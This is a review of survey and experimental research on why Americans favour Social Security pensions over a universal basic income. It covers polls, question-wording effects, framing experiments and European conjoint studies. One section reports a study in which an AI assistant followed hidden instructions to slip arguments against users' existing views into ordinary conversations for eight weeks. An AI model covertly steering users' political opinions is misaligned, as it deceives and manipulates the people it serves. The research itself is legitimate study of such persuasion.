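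Cato also found that 60 percent of people saw Social Security as more like a retirement savings programme they had paid for, and 24 percent as more like a welfare programme. 58 percent wanted benefits in line with what each worker contributed, while 23 percent wanted low earners to get relatively more. In YouGov's mid-May poll, 34 percent believed that most recipients pay in more than they get out, and 18 percent believed the reverse.

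Misunderstanding where the money goes explains only part of this. In Cato's survey, 51 percent knew that payroll taxes fund today's retirees. Another 20 percent thought the government invests their taxes in the trust fund, 8 percent thought the money sits in a personal account, and 21 percent weren't sure. Even if everyone in those last three groups had called Social Security a savings programme, that would be only 49 percent of the sample. So at least 11 percent must have known that their taxes go straight to current retirees and still regarded their benefits as something they had paid for.

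Cato suspects that support among younger workers "could erode quickly" if they understood the financing better. That may be true of some, but people can evidently still feel they have earned a pension after learning how it is financed. This feeling fits the reciprocity criterion in deservingness theory.

Polling on a flat pension tests support for a benefit that still goes to the old but is no longer tied to contributions. Cato asked about paying all retirees the same amount, about $1,800 a month. When the question was worded neutrally, 32 percent supported the idea, 35 percent opposed it, and a third were unsure. When it was presented as an alternative to large tax increases or general benefit cuts, 38 percent supported it and 28 percent opposed it. When people had to choose a side, 48 percent were for it and 52 percent against.

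A flat pension meets less opposition than a UBI but is much less popular than Social Security. Deservingness theory predicts this order for a non-contributory pension. Self-interest and status quo bias predict a similar order, however, because the flat pension of $1,800 is less than the average Social Security benefit of $1,943, and many people would lose money from the change. Among people earning under $30,000, 61 percent supported the flat pension, while 68 percent of those earning over $150,000 opposed it.

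### What people will pay to keep Social Security going

Cato told respondents that Social Security benefits could fall by about a quarter from 2033 if Congress did nothing, and asked what they would accept to prevent that. The answers depended heavily on how Cato described the tax.

| Tax increase described by Cato | Majority answer |
|---|---|
| Payroll taxes "as much as necessary" | 63% in favour |
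| Payroll tax from 12.4 to 16.05 percent | 55% in favour |
| $200 a year | 68% in favour |
| $600 a year | 61% in favour |
| $1,300 a year | 77% against |
| $2,600 a year | 79% against |
| $3,500 or $5,000 a year | About 90% against |

A majority accepted the increase when it was stated as a rate, but more than three-quarters rejected the larger dollar amounts, which describe roughly the same tax. Raising the rate from 12.4 to 16.05 percent adds 3.65 percentage points, or $2,657 a year on the 2025 average wage of about $72,800. The worker and the employer would split this, so about $1,330 would come out of the average worker's pay. Only 17 percent of the sample knew that the current combined rate is about 12 percent, so many of those who accepted 16.05 percent probably had little idea what it would cost them.

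The dollar version is more concrete, but it isn't neutral either, because Cato gave the cost in dollars and the benefit only as a fraction. A quarter of the average benefit is about $486 a month, or more than $5,800 a year. Someone who saw that figure next to the $1,300 cost might answer differently. Cato also didn't test any cost between $600 and $1,300 a year. If support fell steadily over that range, it would drop below half at around $800.

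Whether people expect to get their money back also matters. Cato found that 61 percent would oppose a higher payroll tax if today's workers ended up receiving less than they had paid in. Opposition was 68 percent among people not yet drawing Social Security, while 54 percent of current recipients favoured the higher tax on those terms.

Smaller tax increases also have majority support in other polls. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, which gives people background information on a policy before asking their opinion, surveyed 2,509 adults nationally in February 2026. Its *Common Ground 2026* (2026) reports that 62 percent favoured gradually raising the payroll tax from 6.2 to 6.5 percent for both workers and employers. That would cost the average worker about $218 a year. The result is similar to that of Cato's survey, in which 68 percent accepted a cost of $200,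 although the two organisations differ in their methods and politics.

The same Maryland survey includes the best available test of support for expanding Social Security when the cost is stated. The Program for Public Consultation's *CG Questionnaire Ohio Social Security* (2026) shows that the questions introduced larger benefits as options that "would increase the Social Security shortfall", then described each one. Nationally, 78 percent still favoured raising the minimum benefit from $1,125 to $1,630 a month for people who had worked at least 30 years, knowing that this would add 8 percent to the shortfall. Linking annual increases to the prices of things older people buy, which would add 12 percent, was favoured by 70 percent. However, a larger shortfall is easy to accept because nobody is billed for it.

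People most favor taxes that others would pay. In the Maryland survey, 79 percent wanted to apply the payroll tax to wages above $400,000, which would close 61 percent of the shortfall. Majorities also backed lower benefits for the top fifth of lifetime earners and a retirement age of 68. Together with the rise to 6.5 percent, those measures would cover 102 percent of the shortfall. But the two popular benefit increases would add back 20 percent, so even well-informed respondents supported measures that together, on a simple sum, would leave about 18 percent of the shortfall.

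Few Americans support a payroll tax increase when no benefit is attached to it. YouGov (2026) found in February that only 13 percent wanted a higher Social Security tax, while 49 percent wanted a higher corporate income tax. A more realistic exercise in late 2024 asked people to choose between packages of tax and benefit changes after telling them how much each would do. Its sponsors included AARP and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. According to ThinkAdvisor's *How Everyday Americans Would Fix Social Security* (2025), people were willing to pay more to avoid cuts and wanted extra revenue for specific improvements, such as a credit for time spent caring for relatives.

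According to a commentary from the Center for Retirement Research, surveys can show how much people value Social Security but are probably not much use for designing reforms. The polls support that distinction, as they consistently find that Americans value the programme, but answers about the tax range from 63 percent in favour to about 90 percent against. Most of the questions that stated a cost were also about avoiding a cut in pensions. If people resist losses more strongly than they seek gains, as research on status quo bias suggests, a payroll tax of $1,300 a year to raise pensions would probably be no more popular than one to preserve them.

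### Whether pensions would keep their lead at the same price

The Manhattan Institute's poll asked how the government should pay for making "welfare benefits more generous", not how it should pay for a UBI. Only 10 percent chose higher taxes, 41 percent would cut other spending, and 33 percent didn't want more generous benefits. After hearing that countries with generous universal benefits usually tax most households more heavily, 13 percent would support more generous benefits even if families like theirs paid higher taxes, and 37 percent would do so only if the wealthy paid. Another 35 percent opposed more generous benefits whoever paid.

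Neither question mentioned a UBI or named an amount. The 13 percent cannot fairly be compared with the 61 percent who accepted a $600 tax for Social Security, because a family might imagine a bill far larger than $600. YouGov's matching 13 percent for a higher Social Security tax also does not show that pensions have no lead, because YouGov asked about the tax without offering anything in return.

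None of these polls holds the tax constant and varies only who receives the money, as a fair test would. If each of the 185 million workers covered by Social Security paid another $50 a month, the government would collect $111 billion a year. That would give each current recipient about $129 more a month, or each of roughly 270 million American adults about $34 a month. A pollster could offer the first plan to half of a sample and the second to the other half.

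Most UBI proposals would cost far more than a modest rise in Social Security. Raising all Social Security benefits by 10 percent would cost about $167 billion a year. Paying 270 million adults $1,000 a month would cost about $3.2 trillion a year before any savings from other programmes, nearly twice what Social Security pays out at current average benefits. If a poll stated the full cost of both, the UBI would almost certainly lose. Such a poll would also make the UBI look worse than it is for many households, because most taxpayers would get $12,000 a year back.

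Pensions would probably remain more popular than a UBI if the tax were small. Majorities have accepted taxes of $200 and $600 a year for Social Security, whereas half of likely voters rejected a UBI even though the only mention of cost was a vague reference to government funding. With a tax of $1,300 or more, both might fail, in which case greater support for pensions wouldn't be enough to pass them. Swiss referendums are a stricter test because voters had to decide on real pensions and taxes.

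### Why younger people are keener on a UBI

Americans' views on a UBI differ about as much by age as by party. In the Manhattan Institute's poll, voters under 35 supported it by 49 to 30 percent, the only age group to do so, and voters aged 65 and over opposed it by 67 to 18 percent. In a 2020 Pew poll, 67 percent of adults under 30 were in favour, compared with 26 percent of those 65 and over. There are also more older voters than younger ones. People aged 65 and over made up 28 percent of the Manhattan Institute's likely voters, and those under 35 made up 19 percent.

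Opinion on Social Security fits life-cycle self-interest well. In Cato's survey, 47 percent of under-30s would accept cuts to the benefits of current and future retirees, compared with 6 percent of people 65 and over. When asked to choose, 53 percent of under-30s would protect younger workers from higher taxes even if current retirees lost some benefits, while 89 percent of people 65 and over would protect the retirees.

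However, the theory predicts that retirees should be the strongest supporters of a UBI funded by a payroll tax, but older people are the strongest opponents of a UBI. They may suspect that a UBI would compete with their pensions for money, or replace them, as in Charles Murray's plan. These polls can't confirm that, because the Manhattan Institute's question about replacement mentioned welfare programmes and not Social Security.

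Older people are also more likely to think that benefits should follow contributions. In Cato's survey, 70 percent of people 65 and over wanted Social Security benefits to match what each worker had paid in, compared with 47 percent of under-30s. Someone who believes this has a reason to defend pensions and reject a UBI, regardless of what they would gain from a UBI. Younger people's views are less consistent. Under-35s narrowly preferred universal to targeted assistance in the Manhattan Institute's poll, by 46 to 41 percent, but half of the under-30s in Cato's survey would pay Social Security only to old people in financial need.

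Self-interest better explains differences by income, since people with lower incomes could expect to gain from a UBI. In Pew's 2020 poll, 63 percent of adults in lower-income households favoured a UBI, while most people in middle- and upper-income households opposed it. Support also fell as income rose among Republicans, from 43 percent of those with lower incomes to 17 percent of those with middle incomes and 8 percent of those with upper incomes.

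The age gap may reflect age or generation. If today's young adults keep their views, support for a UBI will grow as they replace older voters, but if people turn against the idea as they age, an ageing electorate will make it harder to pass. Researchers would have to follow the same people for many years, or ask the same question repeatedly over decades, to tell the two explanations apart.

The polls from 2020 and 2026 can be compared only roughly. Good Faith Media's *More Than Half Oppose Universal Basic Income* (2020) gives Pew's results for the age groups that the Manhattan Institute later used. Support was 64 percent among people aged 18 to 34, 45 percent among those aged 35 to 49, and 40 percent among those aged 50 to 64. Excluding the undecided, support among under-35s in the Manhattan Institute's poll was 62 percent, almost the same as in Pew's. Among people 65 and over, support was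 21 percent, down from 27 percent in Pew's poll, also excluding the undecided.

Support in the oldest group seems to have fallen slightly between the two polls. If people's views were fixed for life, it should have risen slightly, because those who turned 65 in that time came from a group with 40 percent support. This is weak evidence that ageing reduces support, but Pew sampled all adults and the Manhattan Institute sampled likely voters, which could easily explain a six-point difference.

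### Whether the gap is American

A UBI has been far more popular in many European countries than in recent American polls. The European Social Survey, an academic project that interviews random samples in many countries, asked about it in 2016 and 2017. Its question was more specific than the American ones, describing a tax-funded monthly income for everyone that would cover essential living costs and replace many other social benefits. Support ranged from about a third in Norway to about four-fifths in Lithuania.

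Support can be high even when the question mentions taxes, although the survey question didn't specify a rate or an amount. Support tended to be higher in poorer countries with weaker social protection and lower in rich ones with generous benefits. A Norwegian has more to lose than a Lithuanian if a basic income replaces other benefits. Pew's 45 percent for the United States would fall well inside the European range, and even the Manhattan Institute's 32 percent is close to the Norwegian result.

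European support was higher still in March 2020, when the Bertelsmann Foundation's eupinions survey found that 71 percent of people in the European Union supported a UBI. Much of Europe was then shutting down because of the pandemic, and millions of people had suddenly lost their earnings, so the result may be a poor guide to opinion in ordinary years.

Pensions also have strong support in Europe. In the same round as its basic income question, the European Social Survey asked how responsible governments should be for old people's living standards. Average scores were high across Europe, but people answered on a scale from 0 to 10, so subtracting support for a UBI from these scores can't give the gap in each country. Still, if support for pensions is high nearly everywhere and support for a UBI varies widely, the gap is probably large in countries such as Norway, as it is in the United States,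 and much smaller in countries such as Lithuania.

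## Experiments on what a benefit is called

Replacing "welfare" with "assistance to the poor" in a survey question raises Americans' support for more spending by about 40 percentage points, though the two phrases probably bring different programmes to mind. When researchers gave a basic income several different names, support hardly changed. This suggests that a better name alone would not close the gap of roughly 40 points that polls show between support for a larger Social Security and support for a UBI.

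### "Welfare" and "assistance to the poor"

Since 1973 the General Social Survey has asked American adults whether the country spends too much, too little or about the right amount on various problems. In 1984 its researchers began randomly assigning some people to hear "welfare" and others to hear "assistance to the poor". Because the assignment was random, a large difference between the groups' answers had to come from the wording.

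*That Which We Call Welfare by Any Other Name Would Smell Sweeter* (Smith, 1987) reports that in a 1984 survey, 64 percent of people who heard "assistance to the poor" said the country spent too little, compared with 25 percent of those who heard "welfare". Smith also compared similar pairs of questions in other organisations' polls going back to 1968, and the average gap was 39 percentage points.

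Other subjects are sensitive to wording too. Rasinski, in *The Effect of Question Wording on Public Support for Government Spending*, analysed the survey's experiments from 1984 to 1986. The 1986 results show how much the effect varies:

| Less popular wording | Said "too little" | More popular wording | Said "too little" | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare | 23% | Assistance to the poor | 63% | 40 |
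| Assistance to big cities | 18% | Solving the problems of the big cities | 48% | 31 |
| Law enforcement | 53% | Halting the rising crime rate | 67% | 14 |
| Assistance to Blacks | 28% | Improving the condition of Blacks | 37% | 9 |
| Drug rehabilitation | 56% | Dealing with drug addiction | 61% | 4 |

In every pair but the first, the more popular wording describes a problem that the government would tackle. Adding a single verb can also increase support. In 1984, Rasinski found more support for spending on "protecting Social Security" than on "Social Security". The same verb may partly explain AARP's finding that 91 percent of Americans want Congress to protect the programme.

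Education reduces the welfare effect but doesn't remove it. In 1986 the gap was 47 points among people whose education ended with high school and 34 points among those who had attended college.

The effect has also lasted. *Assessing External Validity Over Worst-case Subpopulations* (2020) reanalysed the experiment's data from 1986 to 2010, using a method for finding the groups in which a treatment works least well, and found a strong effect. In 2014, 58 percent of white Americans thought the country spent too much on welfare, but only 16 percent thought it spent too much on the poor.

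A common explanation for the gap is that white Americans associate welfare with Black recipients. Truthout's *Why People Love Assistance to the Poor but Hate Welfare* summarises the political scientist Martin Gilens's argument that this association formed in the 1960s, when riots drew media attention to poor Black people in cities. In Smith's data, however, racial attitudes predicted people's answers equally well for both phrases, so they could not explain the gap.

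Smith thought the word "welfare" made people think of waste and abuse. In the 1984 survey, people who opposed more welfare spending were more likely to say their own taxes were too high, while people who opposed more assistance to the poor were slightly less likely to say so. The link between opposing welfare spending and objecting to one's own taxes disappeared in 1985, although Smith found it in four of six surveys.

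### Whether the two phrases mean the same thing

Huber and Paris argue in *Assessing the Programmatic Equivalence Assumption In Question Wording Experiments* that people think of different programmes when they hear "welfare" than when they hear "assistance to the poor". The usual reading of the experiment assumes that the two phrases refer to the same programmes. Someone who hears "welfare" may picture a monthly cheque for an adult without a job, while someone who hears "assistance to the poor" may also think of food banks and homeless shelters. Their answers could then differ even if neither had particular feelings about the word "welfare".

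Some of Smith's own evidence fits this objection. Food stamps help poor people buy food, yet in the polls Smith collected, they were no more popular than welfare. People who like the general idea of helping the poor may not like a specific programme that does it.

Even if Huber and Paris are right, names still matter, because politicians often promote an idea before anyone has settled its rules, and the name then shapes what voters imagine. But the 40-point gap is a poor estimate of how much support a new name could add to a policy whose details voters already know.

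Most UBI polls already avoid calling the payment "welfare", yet fewer than half of Americans support it. Advocates therefore can't expect to gain 40 points by avoiding the word.

### "Freedom Dividend" and "guaranteed income"

Andrew Yang made a UBI the centre of his campaign for the 2020 Democratic presidential nomination and called it a "Freedom Dividend" (The Stanford Daily, *Social psychology Ph.D. student shares research on universal basic income*, 2020). Yang said the name tested better with conservatives than "universal basic income". "Freedom" appeals to a value that many conservatives hold, and "dividend" suggests a return on something people already own. Alaska's annual dividend fits that description because it comes from a state fund built on oil money, but Yang planned to fund his largely through a new value-added tax.

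Independent evidence that the name affects support is weak. The Jain Family Institute's *How to Frame Guaranteed Income Policy* (2021) reports preliminary results from a survey by researchers affiliated with the institute, which helps to design and evaluate cash programmes. Calling the policy a "freedom dividend", a "UBI" or a "negative income tax" made no significant difference to support. The review gives no sample size for this result, so the survey may have been too small to detect an effect of a few points, but it would probably have detected one near 40 points.

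Surprisingly, "negative income tax" did no worse than the other names. The institute considered the label unpromising because it contains both "negative" and "tax". President Nixon's administration had avoided those words by calling its version the "Family Assistance Plan", but Congress never passed it.

Many organisations that favour cash payments now prefer the term "guaranteed income". Martin Luther King Jr. used it, and Anne Price, an advocate quoted in the review, argues that "UBI" has become too closely associated with wealthy technology executives. The Jain Family Institute found no good evidence on which term wins more support.

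Comparing the names "guaranteed income" and "universal basic income" fairly would be difficult, because a guaranteed income may go only to people below an income limit. If "guaranteed income" polled better, the reason might be that people prefer paying the poor to paying everyone. Huber and Paris found the same problem with "welfare".

Explaining a cash benefit may raise support for it more than changing its name. Most respondents in a 2021 private survey that the institute reviewed had never heard of a UBI. In another, from 2017, support for regular cash payments rose by at least ten points when people learned what forms a guaranteed income could take and how the government might fund it.

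A badly chosen comparison can also hurt the case for a basic income. In a Belgian experiment by Legein and colleagues, described in the review, some participants read that a basic income was like the pocket money children receive as members of a family, and the comparison made them think about the cost.

### Appeals to freedom, security and self-interest

Some researchers have kept the policy the same and changed the argument for it. One such method, moral reframing, is to defend a policy with values that its opponents hold. In *The Meaning of Money Matters*, Thomas, Otis and colleagues randomly assigned 628 American adults to one of three descriptions of a UBI. They gave the first group only the policy details. For the second group, they called the UBI "Financial Freedom" and said it would give people more autonomy and get the government out of their decisions. For the third, they called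 it "Social Security for All" and stressed financial stability and protection from job losses.

Conservatives opposed the UBI when they read only the details, but on average they supported it after reading about financial freedom. Describing it as "Social Security for All" did not significantly increase their support. Liberals strongly supported it whichever version they read.

This experiment is the most direct test of whether a UBI would gain support if it were named after a pension program, and the results suggest that it wouldn't. But only about 210 people read each of the three versions, and fewer still were conservatives, so the experiment could easily have failed to detect a modest effect of the "Social Security" label.

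Later work by the same group supported the finding about freedom. *Narratives of freedom reduce conservative opposition to a universal basic income policy* reports three online experiments with a total of 1,895 adults, in which a freedom narrative also weakened stereotypes about welfare recipients. Thomas, Walton and colleagues (2022) then published the research as *Mitigating welfare-related prejudice and partisanship among U.S. conservatives with moral reframing*. The samples were not representative of American voters.

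A larger experiment with similar appeals found no effect. In September 2021, 2,530 American adults read a neutral description of a UBI, which said that taxes would pay for it and it would replace many other benefits. Some then read that it would create a level playing field and encourage self-reliance, and others that it would limit government and cut bureaucracy. Neither argument reduced conservatives' opposition or changed the reasons they gave for it in their own words. Most of the conservatives associated the idea with the Democratic Party, although the text mentioned no party and many of them had never heard of a UBI.

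The two sets of results may differ because freedom is more appealing than efficient government, or because people who have just read about taxes are harder to persuade. Either way, conservative support for a UBI seems to depend heavily on the exact wording. *Cultural theory and policy framing in attitudes toward universal basic income* (Policy & Politics, 2026) reports that the effect of a frame also depends on people's cultural worldviews. An argument that persuades one group may have no effect on another, or even reduce its support.

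Material benefits may persuade some people better than values do. In *Are 'red wall' constituencies really opposed to progressive policy?*, Johnson, Johnson and Nettle (2022) surveyed 858 people in parts of England and Wales where many former Labour voters had switched to the Conservatives. Of two arguments about what a UBI would do for people's lives, the economic one appealed more to people who did not own their homes, and the health one appealed more to homeowners.

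Johnson and colleagues then asked 20 strong opponents of a UBI to write arguments that might persuade people like themselves. They condensed these arguments into six short narratives and showed them to 105 other opponents. Support for a UBI rose markedly after each one. However, the narratives presented only the case in favour, and the researchers set aside the question of cost, which opponents in a real campaign would raise immediately.

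### Eight weeks of arguments from an AI assistant

A single survey can't show what happens when people encounter arguments over several weeks of ordinary life. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this with registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants first used a purpose-built AI assistant for four weeks. The researchers then divided 3,160 of them at random into three groups, from 5 August to 28 September 2026:

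- 1,422 people used an assistant with hidden instructions to argue against their existing view of a UBI. It told supporters why a UBI was a bad idea and opponents why it was a good one, in a sentence or two, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening.
- 1,106 people used the assistant without those instructions.
- 632 people also used the ordinary assistant, but in the final survey they had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

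The researchers measured attitudes with three questions, including one about a UBI of $1,500 a month. They reported the overall effect in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary.

| Form of persuasion | Shift in standard deviations | Shift on a five-point scale | Shift in support for $1,500 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of passing remarks | 0.034 | 0.05 points | 1 percentage point |
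| One open conversation | 0.36 | 0.49 points | 21 percentage points |

All these shifts are towards the side that the AI argued. The shift of one percentage point is too small to distinguish from zero.

The effect was weak partly because the hidden arguments seldom came up. The assistant mentioned a UBI in only about 3.4 percent of its conversations with this group, and 40 percent of the group never saw a mention. Exposure would have been even lower if the researchers had not added an economics news story and suggested conversation topics to the platform partway through.

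Limited exposure to the arguments doesn't fully explain the small effect. Participants whose earlier conversations offered the most openings heard more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest openings, but their views changed no more. Adjusting for who heard an argument raises the estimated effect only to 0.068 standard deviations. A typical stealth conversation contained 54 words in sentences that named the UBI, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

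The field experiment did not test names, but it is relevant because a slogan reaches most voters much as the assistant's remarks did, briefly and while they are thinking about something else. It suggests that such contact has little effect, even on a subject that Velez and colleagues chose because few Americans have firm views on it.

The results may not apply to the whole electorate. About half of the participants were registered Democrats and only 16 percent were Republicans. They were paid to hold at least ten conversations a week and knew they might encounter persuasive material. A company could make an assistant argue more forcefully, but users might object. Even with these restrained instructions, participants rated the assistant as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

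### How much a new name could do

The open conversation shifted support for a UBI by 21 points, which gives a rough idea of how much a persuasive case might achieve. A shift of that size would not close the gap in the general polls from 2025 and 2026, where support for expanding Social Security was at least 29 points higher than support for a UBI. A benefit's name also has a much smaller effect on support than a whole conversation.

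Even the 21-point figure probably overstates what UBI advocates could gain, because it combines supporters who heard arguments against a UBI with opponents who heard arguments for it. Supporters moved by 0.42 standard deviations and opponents by only 0.22. In *Measuring and Framing Support for Universal Basic Income*, Jordan, Ferguson and Haglin (2022) also found in a survey experiment that arguments against a UBI moved support more than arguments for it did. They expected more campaigning on a UBI to widen the divide between the parties.

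An advocate who gains a few points of support with a phrase like "Freedom Dividend" could therefore lose them once opponents reply. Most of the experiments with names and justifications showed people only one side, so they don't directly measure the effect of a reply. But conservatives tend to connect a UBI with the Democrats even when nobody has mentioned a party, which suggests that they would soon make the same connection with a neutral or conservative-sounding name.

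Effects may also fade without a reply. Velez and colleagues measured views immediately after the open conversation but did not run the follow-up survey they had planned, so nobody knows how long that shift lasted. In a separate test on the same platform, they had the assistant argue that social media was good for mental health. Views moved by 0.17 standard deviations while the instruction was active, but the effect fell to 0.10 three weeks later and to 0.03 by the final survey.

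A name might last longer if the programme's rules matched it. "Social Security for All" is an awkward name for a UBI because most Americans think of Social Security as something they have paid for, and nobody has to pay in to get a UBI. An opponent could easily undermine the name by pointing this out. "Dividend" has a similar weakness when the money comes from a new tax.

Changing a program's rules does not make an unpopular name popular, at least not quickly. In 1996 Congress added time limits and stricter work requirements to cash welfare. The Scholars Strategy Network's *What Americans Think about Poverty and How to Reduce It* reports that poll answers still depend heavily on whether the question mentions welfare or poverty. According to research by Joe Soss and Sanford Schram, cited by Truthout, more Americans believed in 2003 than in 1989 that welfare made people dependent.

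A new programme may avoid the stigma attached to existing welfare. In the 1970s, a Canadian experiment offered a guaranteed income to everyone in the town of Dauphin, Manitoba, with payments that fell as other income rose. In *More Normal than Welfare*, Calnitsky (2016) studied participants' accounts and found that they attached little stigma to the money. Even people who disapproved of welfare felt able to accept it. The programme differed from welfare in its rules as well as its name, including eligibility for the whole town, so the name alone can't explain the low stigma.

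How a government delivers a benefit also affects support for it. Faricy and Ellis described otherwise identical social programmes as either tax breaks or direct spending, and the tax breaks were generally more popular, especially among Republicans. Ashok and Huber found that people prefer indirect spending regardless of who gains from it. This preference may help explain why a larger child tax credit was much more popular than a UBI in AP-NORC's poll, although the two policies also differ in cost and who receives the money.

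Adding work to the offer has made an even larger difference. In a 1968 Gallup poll that Smith cites, 32 percent of Americans supported welfare payments of up to $3,200 a year for a family of four. Support was 77 percent for a government guarantee of enough work for a family's wage earner to earn up to the same amount.

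## Experiments on who receives a benefit and on what conditions

Gallup's 1968 questions about welfare and guaranteed work changed the recipients, the conditions and the name at once. Conjoint experiments vary such features separately. Most have been run in Europe, and their results are more favorable to a UBI than American polls are. Paying the rich as well as the poor lowered support in Spain but made no clear difference in Finland or Britain. Having no work condition lowered support slightly in Finland and raised it somewhat in Germany. How the government would pay for the scheme usually mattered more.

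### How a conjoint experiment isolates one feature

In a typical conjoint experiment, each person sees two policy proposals side by side, then picks one or gives each a score. A computer chooses every feature of the proposals at random, so those with a work condition are, on average, about as generous as those without one and are funded in the same ways. If their average scores differ by more than chance would explain, the condition must be the reason. A vignette experiment works the same way but presents each proposal as a short text.

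Suppose a survey varies only two features, and people score each proposal from 0 to 10. These are invented average scores:

| | No work condition | Recipients must look for work | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rich pay | 5.4 | 5.8 | 5.6 |
| Everyone pays | 4.0 | 4.8 | 4.4 |
| Average | 4.7 | 5.3 | |

The work condition raises the average from 4.7 to 5.3, a difference of 0.6 points. Researchers call the two averages marginal means and the difference between them the average marginal component effect. This effect is averaged over everything else in the survey, so the 0.6 combines an increase of 0.4 points when the rich pay with one of 0.8 when everyone pays.

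An average effect also doesn't reveal what most people want. If dropping the work condition raised the score by one point for 60 people out of 100 and lowered it by two points for the other 40, the average change would be:

(60 × 1 − 40 × 2) ÷ 100 = −0.2

The condition would look popular even though a majority preferred the scheme without it.

### The main experiments

The most detailed results come from four countries:

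- In Finland, Rincón, Vlandas and Hiilamo, in *What's not to like?*, showed 1,000 people four pairs of cash benefits each in March 2019 and asked how likely they were to vote for each one. They kept 653 people after dropping those who rushed or contradicted themselves.
- In Spain, Rincón García, in *Who’s in for no strings*, used the same design in the same month and kept 748 people out of 1,000.
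- In Germany, Busemeyer and Rinscheid (2025), in *Between ideology and self-interest*, analysed a survey from August 2022 in which 4,500 people each scored three versions of a basic income, drawn from 576 possible combinations.
- In Britain, Nettle, Chrisp and colleagues, in *What do British people want from a welfare system?*, asked 800 adults to choose between two welfare schemes 15 times. Each scheme had ten features, including its effects on poverty and health.

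| Feature | Finland | Spain | Germany | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying everyone, not only people in need | No clear effect | Lowers support | Not varied | No clear effect |
| No work condition | Slightly less popular than a duty to seek work | Little effect | Raises support | No clear effect |
| Including recent arrivals | No clear effect | Less popular than a citizens-only rule | Lowers support | Lowers support slightly |
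| Very small payment | Lowers support | Lowers support | Lowers support | Lowers support |
| Cutting other benefits to fund it | Lowers support, especially cuts to universal services | Lowers support | Less popular than taxing the rich, more popular than a higher value-added tax | Not varied |
| Taxing the rich | Raises support | Raises support | Raises support | A wealth tax is more popular than borrowing |

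### Paying the rich and asking nothing in return

When pollsters ask directly, most Americans say they prefer helping people in need over helping everyone. But British respondents showed no significant preference for a means test when they also had to consider taxes and poverty. Nettle and colleagues suspect that people care who deserves help, but that larger concerns outweigh this. A poll that asks only about eligibility may therefore exaggerate how much eligibility would affect a vote.

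In Spain, universality did reduce support. Rincón García found that even left-wing respondents, often assumed to be natural supporters of a UBI, rated universal payments 4.41 out of 10 on average, compared with 4.58 for all the schemes they saw. Right-wing respondents rated them 3.88, compared with 4.39. People with low incomes also preferred benefits for the poor to benefits for everyone, and they did not favour universal payments more than people with higher incomes did. That contradicts the simplest self-interest theory, although poor people may reasonably expect more from a benefit that goes only to the poor.

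Finnish respondents cared more about what recipients had to do. On a scale from 0 to 10, schemes for people who were looking for work or unable to work scored 4.66, and schemes with no conditions scored 4.49. Rincón and colleagues conclude that the lack of conditions is the most contentious part of a UBI. But the difference is only 0.17 points, and schemes that required training or community work scored 4.17, lower than schemes with no conditions. This is a problem for the "participation income" proposed by the economist Anthony Atkinson, which would pay everyone who does something useful for society, whether or not it is a job.

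German respondents preferred a basic income without conditions to every conditional version tested. Busemeyer and Rinscheid had expected the opposite, because German social insurance ties benefits closely to work. They suggest that the country's 2005 labour market reforms, known as Hartz IV, made conditions unpopular by putting strong pressure on unemployed people to accept jobs and training. Poorer respondents, who are more likely to need such benefits, objected to conditions more than richer ones did. If this explanation is right, work conditions may lose some of their appeal when more people fear having to meet them.

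Germany seems to be an exception, however. In his 2023 book on the popularity of basic income, which Busemeyer and Rinscheid draw on, Tijs Laenen concludes that schemes with some condition, such as willingness to work or train, are generally more popular than unconditional ones. Laenen also worked on two vignette surveys in Belgium. In the first, Laenen, Van Hootegem and Rossetti found that some types of basic income were more popular than others (*The multidimensionality of public support for basic income*). For the second, which Laenen, Mulayi and colleagues describe in *Basic Income in Belgium survey*, researchers asked 3,000 people in spring 2021 about schemes that varied in their rules and in their effects on poverty and unemployment. Vanderborght (2025) reports in a summary of that project, *BABEL Basic income in Belgium*, that people were least likely to accept a basic income that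 seemed to undermine reciprocity.

Someone can like one part of a UBI and dislike another. *Dimensions of controversy*, by Gielens, Roosma and Achterberg, found that Dutch people hold distinct but related opinions on paying everyone, redistributing income and setting no conditions. A single poll question about a UBI combines all three.

### Immigrants

Rules that keep out recent immigrants tend to make a basic income more popular. *Citizens' Opinions About Basic Income Proposals Compared* (Stadelmann-Steffen and Dermont, 2019) reports conjoint experiments in Finland and Switzerland. Support was higher in Finland, but people in both countries favoured schemes that restricted access for non-nationals. All the proposals were forms of basic income, so the experiments did not test whether people would prefer a benefit with a work condition.

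The other Finnish experiment found no significant difference between limiting a benefit to citizens and opening it to residents. This may be because Rincón and colleagues combined residence requirements of six months, one year and five years. In Germany, respondents treated citizens and long-term residents much alike, but support dropped when one year of residence was enough to qualify. The length of residence may therefore matter more than nationality. A UBI with a waiting period of several years might avoid most of the drop in support in Germany without excluding settled immigrants.

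Social Security's work requirement has a similar effect. Contributions may appeal to people partly because they keep out newcomers, as well as because they reward work.

### The size of the payment

Larger payments are more popular up to a point. In the German experiment, support rose as the monthly amount increased from €400 to €1,200, but was no higher at €1,600. The lowest amount was slightly below the basic unemployment benefit, which came with extra help for housing. In Finland, a payment of €200 reduced support, while raising the payment above basic living costs made little difference.

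A UBI that starts small and grows, as many public pensions did, would therefore begin with one of its least popular versions. Philippe Van Parijs has proposed starting this way, with a "eurodividend" of €200 a month for everyone in the European Union. The experiments suggest that proposing a small payment is not an easy way to win a first vote, though they don't show that people would object to the payment once they were receiving it.

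Views on the amount also depend on income. Vanderborght reports that Belgians with lower incomes and less education are more likely to favour a generous basic income. The German experiment showed the same pattern by income. Germans in their fifties also responded more strongly to a generous amount than the youngest adults did, although younger people are usually keener on a UBI. Busemeyer and Rinscheid suggest that people in their fifties may feel more at risk from changes in the labour market.

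### Replacing existing benefits

Paying for a UBI by cutting other programmes usually makes it less popular. In Rincón's Spanish results, as summarised in a London School of Economics blog post (LSE, 2022), cuts to existing welfare spending significantly reduced support for cash transfers.

Left and right reacted to different cuts, however. These are the average scores that Rincón García reports for universal payments in Spain:

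| Political position | All universal payments | Funded by cutting universal services | Funded by cutting targeted benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 4.41 | 3.64 | 4.80 |
| Centre | 4.03 | 3.68 | 4.16 |
| Right | 3.88 | 5.00 | 3.18 |

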